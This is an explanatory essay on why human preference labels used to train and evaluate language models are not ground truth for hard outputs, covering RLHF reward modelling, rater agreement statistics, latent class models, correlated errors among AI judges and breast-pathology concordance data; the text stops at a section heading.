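# When human preference labels are not ground truth for hard model outputs

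## What a preference label is and what it is supposed to measure

A preference label is a record that a person judged one output of an AI system better than another. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels to train their models, and often use new ones to check whether the training worked. In both uses, the label is a proxy for something else, usually the quality of the output. How good a proxy it can be depends on who is judging, what they are judging, and whether there is any fact for the judgment to get right. Such a fact is called ground truth, for example whether an answer is correct, regardless of anyone's opinion of it.

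Suppose a model writes two twelve-page proofs of the same theorem. Proof A is valid. Proof B divides by a quantity that can be zero on page nine, which invalidates the rest of the proof, but it is more fluent and written more confidently. A rater, meaning a person who judges model outputs, compares the proofs for twenty minutes and picks B. She may have found no mistakes in either and chosen the clearer one, or misread a sound step in A as a gap. Or perhaps nobody told her whether to judge validity or readability, and she chose the proof she would rather read. In every case, the database records the same preference for B over A. That entry is accurate as a record of her choice but wrong about which proof is valid.

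### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses labels of this kind to train a model to produce outputs that people favor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and said which showed the better behavior, or that the two were equally good. The researchers discarded pairs that a contractor could not compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement that had no obvious formula.

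Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs by predicting which ones the contractors would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy, the model that produces the outputs, to earn high scores from the reward model. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model's predictions replace the contractors' judgments because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can provide.

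After training, the raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of one team. Their agreement could not reveal a mistake that both groups were prone to make. Another result in the paper is closer to ground truth because anyone with the source text can check whether an output adds information. On tasks such as summarization, where everything in the output should come from the input, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time.

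### The rater inside the formula

To turn choices into scores, developers need a theory of how a rater chooses. Nearly all of them start from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, or scores, of the two outputs. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for A raises it to 73%, two points to 88% and three to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

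The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two outputs' scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and a high score doesn't show that an output is good. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". Preference labels are also relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

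*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number per output accounts for them, and it doesn't matter which rater judges. Real raters violate all three. A person may prefer a detailed reply to a short one and a very detailed reply to the detailed one, but choose the short reply over the very detailed one because the latter is unreadable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. It also cites a proof that when raters' preferences differ, researchers cannot recover the distribution of those preferences from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more outputs. Pooling everyone's choices still yields a score, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this score is not a neutral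 "human preference", because it depends on whose comparisons were included and the rule used to combine them.

For hard material, the treatment of rater error matters more than any of this. The plain formula treats errors as random and assumes they become rarer as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this underestimated error, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Both versions treat errors as random, so neither accounts for a bias that raters share. If 70% of raters prefer the invalid proof B because it reads better, the formula fits their labels well by scoring B about 0.85 points higher, the natural logarithm of 70/30. Collecting ten times as many labels from similar raters would make that estimate more precise but leave B ahead.

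The true reward is how good an output really is. It differs from the rater's judgment of the output and from the reward model's prediction of that judgment. Technical papers often merge these three quantities. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) defines the "true reward function" as the one "representing human preferences", and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes fitting preference labels as a way to approximate the "ground-truth reward function". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes them, with a reward model that approximates human preferences and a ground-truth reward that stays unobserved.

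In a video game, the quantity a preference label is supposed to measure can be observed, because the game keeps score. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained one agent on the real score, another on the choices of an artificial rater that always preferred the clip with more points, and a third on human choices. On some tasks, the agent trained on human choices did better than the agent trained on the score itself. The researchers suggested that human choices may form a better-shaped reward, meaning one that is easier to learn from. A judgment can thus be more useful because it departs from the official measure. But the researchers could establish this only because they had the score for comparison, and there is no such score for a twelve-page proof.

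### Extension, evidence or authority

Whether the rater who chose proof B made a mistake depends on what the developers wanted from her. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. A rater may extend the designers' own judgment, answering as they would if they had time to look at every case. She may provide evidence about something that is true regardless of what the designers think. Or she may have the authority, as part of a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

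InstructGPT is Coyne's leading example of extension. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a chat room and selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with a specific group's stated preferences, not with any broader "human values". Ground truth here is the researchers' opinion, so a label that departs from it is an error, and the researchers can overrule the rater without giving a reason.

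On the evidence reading they need a reason, because her judgment might be right where theirs is wrong. What counts as right depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is whether a drug dose is safe, all the raters and the designers can be wrong. But if the question is whether people find a joke offensive, the correct answer is the spread of opinion. If 60% of the community takes offense, the label should record 60%, and a rater among the other 40% has made no error.

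By contrast, labels that carry authority record a decision rather than a finding. Coyne holds that the public is owed a say in whether a chatbot should take a stance on a controversial political matter. When a representative panel answers that question, critics can object that the panel was unfairly selected or its verdict unreasonable, but there is no correct answer to check the verdict against.

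Only the reading of a label as evidence about a fact suits the two proofs. Even if the designers, the contractors and a random sample of the public all voted for B, the denominator on page nine could still be zero. Designers who see raters as an extension of themselves can reach the same reading if they want raters to judge what is true. Coyne notes that they should then choose raters for that ability rather than for their resemblance to the designers.

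Raters are seldom told which role they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but left open whether contractors should apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of those words. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. This is plausible but untested, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change the way raters approach their task.

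### Taste and correctness

Some preferences cannot be wrong. In Coyne's scheme, whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer. A user who likes the neutral version may misclick or later change her mind, but no expert could show her that she really prefers the other one. If she picks the friendlier of two replies about medication and that reply gives the wrong dose, her preference is just as sincere, but acting on it could injure her.

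Coyne treats raters as a source of evidence on questions of dosage, reasoning that the designers know no more about it than the raters do. That is a good argument against deferring to the designers, but it doesn't make the raters knowledgeable, and Coyne says the evidence role requires expertise in the subject.

In practice a single label usually mixes taste with correctness. "Helpfulness" alone covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, all of which the rater has to compress into one choice. Some interfaces let her mark how strong her preference is, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label does not record which qualities decided the choice or how much each one counted. The reward model has to infer this from patterns across similar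 examples, and it tends to pick up surface features, such as length or a confident tone, that are visible without checking the content. Coyne recommends that developers collect separate labels for separable qualities, each from suitable raters. This costs more, and somebody must still decide how much a pleasant tone should weigh against a correct dose.

### Measuring the raters

When a comparison has a correct answer, researchers can measure raters' accuracy as well as their agreement. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of proofs, and exactly one proof in each pair is valid. Their agreement is how often they choose the same proof, and each rater's accuracy is how often they choose the valid one. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. If both raters always pick the more fluent proof, and that proof is valid in half the pairs, they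 agree 100% of the time but are right only 50% of the time, the same as random guessing. When many raters make a mistake in the same direction, it is called a shared error, and averaging over more raters does not remove it.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree, whether they come from different raters or from the same rater a month later. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users want to measure. The two raters above are highly reliable, and their labels are a valid measure of fluency, but those labels are worthless as a measure of mathematical correctness.

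Accuracy is the figure most people want, but it is the hardest to obtain because somebody has to know the right answers. The best available determination of the truth is called a reference standard. For the proofs, it might be the verdict of a specialist who had a week to read them. Agreement can be measured without a reference standard by having a second rater label the same items.

A hard output is one whose quality a given rater cannot determine reliably with the time, knowledge and tools available. Hardness therefore depends on the rater and these resources as well as on the output. A twelve-page proof is hard for a rater with twenty minutes but may be routine for a specialist with a week. If the model also writes the proof in the formal language of a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, then a rater with no specialist training can establish that the steps are valid. People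 must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

Preference labels have worked as well as they have partly because checking an output is often easier than producing it. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can recognize the behavior they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Few of their contractors could have steered a simulated robot through a backflip, but judging whether it had landed one took seconds. Lambert makes the same point about text, where telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

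That advantage has limits. A mathematician may find it easier to check proofs than to invent them herself, yet still be unable to check one from a system that can prove things she cannot. Checking can also be nearly as much work as producing the answer. The rater can reject proof B by finding one bad line, but to be sure that proof A has none, she must check all twelve pages.

### Why the difference matters more now

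AI systems have improved fastest on tasks that don't need a human rater. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found accelerating progress in three metrics. These are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer and developers can train directly on the result. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

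Later measurements suggest something similar. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. They conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.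 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

These last verdicts came from people rather than a program. METR's staff decided which evaluations were useful and the reviewers decided which papers were good enough, so the evidence for a gap on open-ended work rests on human judgments of outputs that are hard to judge. The judges were specialists, and the work apparently failed by a wide margin. Judging will be harder when the work is longer or closer to the standard.

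## What agreement between raters says about their accuracy

Developers rarely have a reference standard for the outputs they most want judged, so they usually report how often their raters agree. Ouyang and colleagues described agreement among InstructGPT's raters as "quite high", at 72.6% of comparisons for the contractors who produced its training data and 77.3% for a second group of contractors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an earlier paper on summaries, reported 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so these raters were doing more than guessing, but how accurate they were depends on why they agreed.

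### The simple case

Suppose two raters compare outputs A and B, one of which is better. Each rater picks the better one with probability p, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. They agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

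Agreement of 73% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and 77.3% implies 87%. Raters who disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons could still be fairly accurate. But raters who are right only 16% of the time would also agree on 73% of comparisons, so anyone using the formula has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

The summary project allows a partial test. On comparisons with enough labels, a single contractor agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, about as often as contractors agreed with one another. If all the raters were independent and equally skilled, each would be right 83% of the time, and a majority of three contractors would be right 92% of the time and match a researcher on 78% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. This simple model predicts the benefit of extra raters well here, but it would fit just as well if the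 contractors and researchers merely shared a taste for a certain kind of summary, because the calculation uses only rates of agreement and no ground truth.

The formula assumes equal skill, equal difficulty and independent errors. If one rater is always right and the other is right 73% of the time, they agree on 73% of items, and the formula's 84% is wrong for both. If both raters always get 46% of the items right because they are easy, and guess at random on the rest because they are hard, they again agree on 73% of items, but each is right only 73% of the time. For equally skilled raters who beat chance on average, variation in difficulty always makes the formula overestimate their accuracy.

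In the summary project, the researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. The formula would convert that to 97% accuracy, but raters who have discussed a comparison are no longer independent. Agreement would rise whether the discussion exposed mistakes or led one researcher to defer to another.

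### When raters follow the same cue

Shared errors can make agreement a much less reliable guide to accuracy than unequal skill or difficulty can. Suppose two raters can't check the content of a set of hard items, so both rely on a visible cue, such as which answer is more polished. Each independently picks the answer the cue favors 90% of the time, but that answer is the better one on only 30% of these items.

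The raters agree when both follow the cue or both go against it:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Each is right when she follows a cue that happens to be right or goes against one that is wrong:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%

If a developer put the 82% into the formula, it would give an accuracy of 90%, which is how accurately each rater reports the cue. If the cue were right 80% of the time, the raters would be right 74% of the time and would still agree on 82% of items. An agreement rate of 82% is compatible with any accuracy from 10% to 90%, depending on how often the cue is right.

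### When more raters help

If raters are independent and each is right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. By the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), the accuracy of a majority approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, provided the voters are independent and each is better than chance.

Among raters who follow the cue, by contrast, accuracy falls as the panel grows. A single rater is right 34% of the time, the majority of a panel of three 31%, and the majority of a very large panel 30%, because it follows the cue on practically every item. The single rater does slightly better because she occasionally goes against the cue, which is usually wrong. In a larger panel, the other raters outvote her when she does.

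A large panel nearly always chooses the option that most of the people the developer might have hired would choose. Adding raters therefore helps on items where most of these people would choose correctly, and makes an error more likely where most would choose wrongly. The accuracy of a very large panel is the share of items on which most of these people would be right.

Statisticians summarize the redundancy in a panel with an effective number of raters. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, then

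effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of independent raters approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Researchers have applied the formula mainly to AI judges, which are language models that compare outputs in place of people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten such judges on comparisons with known answers. The average error correlation was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Ignoring this redundancy can create false confidence about which system is better. For one category of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs. In 28% of the sets, the difference between two systems was statistically significant when the researchers counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each pair once.

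*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even more redundancy among nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

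Model judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different providers, each 91% to 93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the number of independent judges it was equivalent to from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just the three leading models from different providers reached 93.3%, so a more independent panel isn't necessarily more accurate.

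Human raters may be less redundant. Kohli estimates that ten people rating the same tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. This is weak evidence that human panels avoid shared errors, because the estimate comes from pooled answers rather than from tracking individual raters. The reference standard was also the majority answer of 100 people, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

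The effective number also does not indicate whether a panel's majority is usually right. In the cue example, the error correlation is 0.6 whether the cue is right 30% or 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy approaches 30% in the first case and 70% in the second.

### Correcting for chance

Kappa, in the version for two raters known as Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each rater gave the same mix of verdicts but assigned them to items at random:

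kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort grading criteria into three types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but because they put most criteria in the same category, chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. The resulting kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was about 0.43.

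Because expected agreement depends on how common each verdict is, the same agreement rate can yield very different kappas. Suppose two raters each mark 100 outputs "pass" or "fail":

| | Verdicts split evenly | Nine in ten are "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both say fail | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
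| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the right-hand column, each rater passes 90% of the outputs, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The lower kappa reflects a real disagreement about which outputs are bad. Each rater fails ten outputs, but they have only five of those in common. That is poor reliability if the purpose is to catch bad outputs, despite the 90% agreement.

Yet the raters in the right-hand column may be just as skilled. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would produce the left-hand column if half the outputs were truly acceptable and the right-hand column if 95% were. A difference in kappa between two datasets may therefore reflect differences in the data more than differences in the raters' skill.

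Correcting for chance is simpler with preference labels. If the interface shuffles which output appears first, each position wins about half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. The two raters who follow the misleading cue get 0.64, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable. Kappa doesn't correct for agreement caused by a shared cue.

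Two related statistics cover other kinds of data. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than from raters or error. If item differences contribute a variance of 2, harsh and lenient raters 0.5 and everything else 1.5, the ICC is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a scale it can count a gap between 1 and 7 as worse than one between 6 and 7. Neither statistic separates quality from other features that raters respond to. If everyone gives longer answers higher scores, the ICC counts differences in length as differences between items. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* uses the example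 of fever to show that reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since clinicians can agree on who has a fever without having identified a single disease.

Low agreement doesn't prove that raters' errors are independent. Kohli's nine AI judges made many of the same mistakes even though their alphas were between 0.55 and 0.58, which annotation researchers consider only moderate.

### Three kinds of noise

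Disagreement has several causes, which call for different remedies. Borgohain and Mariathas classify them using a scheme by Kahneman and colleagues for variation in professional judgment. Level noise arises because some raters are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise arises because raters differ case by case. For example, one physician may be stricter than another about missing warnings but more relaxed about jargon. Occasion noise arises because the same person may judge the same answer differently on different days.

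Level noise matters most when raters give scores or pass/fail verdicts. It tends to cancel out in comparisons, since a harsh rater marks down both outputs. Pattern noise doesn't cancel out, because a rater who dislikes jargon will keep choosing the output with less of it. Averaging one rater's repeated judgments can remove her occasion noise, but averaging out her pattern noise requires judgments from other raters.

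Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed part of HealthBench, a dataset for testing medical AI, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments of whether a model's response met a given criterion. Differences in harshness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so correcting for harsh graders would achieve almost nothing. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered that rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

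The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise together, but this overstates the noise. Their model has no separate term for the response, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad responses. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, researchers would also need physicians to judge the same cases again later.

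Differences between repeated judgments are sometimes more than random noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent ratings in two RLHF datasets lean in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency alone probably wouldn't shift the averages that far. But the consistent raters may also hold different values from those removed, in which case the filtering changed whose opinions the labels reflect as well as how reliably they reflect them.

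Raters' standards can also drift over months. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including the same type of comparison in most batches, a model's summary against a human-written one, and tracking how often contractors preferred each. The preference rate stayed roughly constant. This check would catch a general shift in taste, but not day-to-day noise that averages out over a batch.

Shared error lies outside the scheme, so raters can reduce all three kinds of noise without becoming more accurate.

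### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Agreement rates treat raters as interchangeable. With three or more raters on the same items, statisticians can try to work out who is accurate, even if nobody knows the right answers. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were concerned with errors in patient records. For each rater, the method estimates a table showing how often she gives each verdict for each true answer. Anyone who knew the true answers could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who had the tables could work out the likely answers. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they alternated between the two:

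1. Start with a guess about each item, usually the raters' vote. If two out of three raters pass an output, treat it as 67% likely to be acceptable.
2. Taking these guesses as correct, count each rater's errors. The output above counts as two-thirds acceptable and one-third unacceptable. Also count how common each answer is.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for every item, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors.
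4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives each answer a weight, which is how common the answer is multiplied by each rater's probability of giving her verdict if that answer were true. The answer's probability is proportional to this weight. Suppose "pass" and "fail" are equally common, one rater is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The best rater says "fail" and the other two say "pass". Since the answers are equally common, we can leave that factor out, and the weights are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for "fail" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for "pass". "Fail" is therefore 80% likely, even though most of the raters said "pass".

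The method estimates each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree with one another. The rater who is 90% accurate agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and they agree with each other on 52%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If errors are independent and equally likely whichever answer is correct, each of these numbers is the product of two raters' skills, where skill means twice the accuracy minus one. The square of the best rater's skill is then 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so her skill is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. In effect, the method gives a high accuracy to someone who agrees with the others more than they agree with each other. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives general formulas for three tests that make this use of agreement explicit.

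Two raters aren't enough for this calculation with one population, but *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two can be enough with two populations. Two tests on one population yield four proportions, only three of which can vary freely because the four must add up to one. There are five unknowns: each test's false positive rate and false negative rate, and the disease rate. If the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, the second population adds three observed proportions but only one unknown, its own disease rate, which makes six numbers for six unknowns. The two disease rates must differ, or the second population doesn't help.

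Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium, where they estimated disease rates of 2.7% and 72%. They estimated the tests' false-negative rates at 3.4% and 3.1%. These were close to the rates observed in patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, of whom the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This check came from the same sanatorium study that supplied half the data, and it didn't cover false positives. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in their example look for a skin reaction.

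Later methods allow for difficulty. One of them, GLAD, estimates an ability α for each rater and an ease β for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

An able rater is nearly always right on an easy item, but on harder items, as β falls to zero, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) combines several such features in one model, including how sharply an item separates good raters from bad ones and how easily someone could guess the answer. The paper tests the model on five dentists' readings of thousands of X-rays for early tooth decay, and on judgments of whether one sentence implies another. Models that both included difficulty and let a rater's accuracy differ between positive and negative items could reproduce the pattern of votes, while the original Dawid-Skene model couldn't.

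This describes how people vote better, but the model was fitted to the votes, not to a reference standard, and Han and colleagues say it infers "consensus categories". Suppose nine in ten raters pass an output. The votes would be the same whether it is an easy item whose right answer is "pass" or a deceptive one whose right answer is "fail".

### Why shared errors defeat these methods

Statisticians call these methods latent class models because they treat the true answer as a hidden, or latent, category. The key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model is that raters' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). If raters rely on the same cue, the hidden category that best explains their votes may be that cue rather than the true answer.

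The two raters from the earlier example follow a misleading cue and are each right 34% of the time. A third rater, an expert, ignores the cue and is right 90% of the time. The two followers agree with each other on 82% of items, but each agrees with the expert on only 37%. The calculation that correctly identified the best rater above now reverses their accuracies, putting the followers at 90% and the expert at 34%.

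The method then treats the expert's vote as mild evidence for the opposite answer. Its final labels are right 27% of the time, while a simple majority of the three raters would be right 41% of the time. More items wouldn't help, because the three raters' votes are independent once the cue is fixed. The model therefore fits the data perfectly, and no test of fit could reveal the mistake. In a mirror-image solution, the followers are usually wrong, but analysts normally discard such solutions by assuming that most raters beat chance.

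In real data the harm is usually less extreme. Kohli found that the Dawid-Skene method lowered the AI panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. On the first dataset, the panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of that gap, so allowing for difficulty would not have closed it.

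Medical researchers have long known that tests may not be independent, because two of them may measure the same substance in the body or all of them may miss mild cases (*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*). Estimates that assume independence often overstate the tests' accuracy. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, compares several such estimates with a reference standard. For three hearing tests on 666 people, the model estimated false-positive rates between 13% and 31%, but the true rates were between 36% and 54%.

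Another of Spencer's cases comes from a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three ways, whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade. Researchers checked the answers against university records. For a question about grades of D or F, the latent class model estimated that 2% of those who had received one failed to report it, while the records showed 26%. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade or is hiding it is likely to leave it out however the question is worded, so the answers tended to agree even when they were wrong, and the model treated them as accurate.

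Spencer builds on a mathematical explanation by Uebersax. The model's hidden category is whatever best accounts for the agreement between tests. Under fairly general conditions, the tests appear at least as accurate at detecting that category as they are at detecting the real condition. This result requires that the tests respond to the real condition only through the hidden category, which is true of the two cue followers but not of the expert, whose accuracy the model understates.

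Shared errors can persist even in a large panel. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that in some cases, even though every judge is better than chance, methods that assume independence keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges vote. Sometimes the judges converge on the wrong answer, and these methods treat their agreement as overwhelming evidence. In the same cases, a method that uses information about how the judges influence or resemble one another can bring the error rate toward zero, but the votes alone may not supply that information.

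Albert and Dodd studied that difficulty in diagnostic testing. According to an NIH summary, they found that estimates of accuracy depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about how the tests' errors are related, and that the data can almost never show which assumption is right. The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* suggest that analysts may still do better with a flawed latent class model than by treating one imperfect test as the truth. In later work, Albert and Dodd found that having a reference standard for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumption about related errors. A specialist might need a week to provide that standard for each of the twelve-page proofs.

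## How agreement falls as cases get harder: evidence from diagnosis

Medical researchers have built reference standards for some very hard judgments, so their work shows what happens to agreement as cases get harder. One such judgment is the diagnosis of breast biopsies, which about 1.6 million women in the United States have each year. A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and assigns it to a category. The categories range from benign tissue to invasive cancer. The categories in between are atypia, an abnormal growth that isn't cancer but raises the risk of it, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct. A woman whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may have surgery or radiation she doesn't need.

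### 115 pathologists and 240 biopsies

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) tested 115 pathologists from eight US states on 240 biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 cases, with one slide per case and no time limit, knowing only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. The researchers compared these 6,900 readings with the diagnoses of a panel of three internationally recognized breast pathologists.

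In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013), the panel's three experts first read every slide alone, without knowing the original diagnosis or each other's readings. When they disagreed, they received their initial readings back, looked at the slide together through a microscope with several eyepieces, and talked until all three accepted one diagnosis. Before any discussion, they agreed unanimously on 75% of the 240 cases. Their individual initial readings matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time.

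| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists who matched it | Read it as more severe | Read it as less severe | Panel members' own first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |
| All cases | 75.3% | 10% | 15% | 90.3% |

Agreement was 75.3% overall, but it was 48 percentage points higher for invasive cancer than for atypia. Of the 27 pathologists who read one of the atypia slides, 13 called it atypia, nine called it benign and five called it DCIS. The experts were also least consistent on atypia.

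Experience made less difference than the type of case. Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. Those with a primary academic post matched it 81% of the time, and those with no academic affiliation 74%. The 27 participants who had specialist training or said their colleagues considered them experts matched it 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

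The pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. They matched the panel on 79% of the readings they felt confident about and on 60% of the others. But they felt confident about more than four-fifths of their readings, so about 70% of the mismatches came from those readings.

### The pathologists' objections

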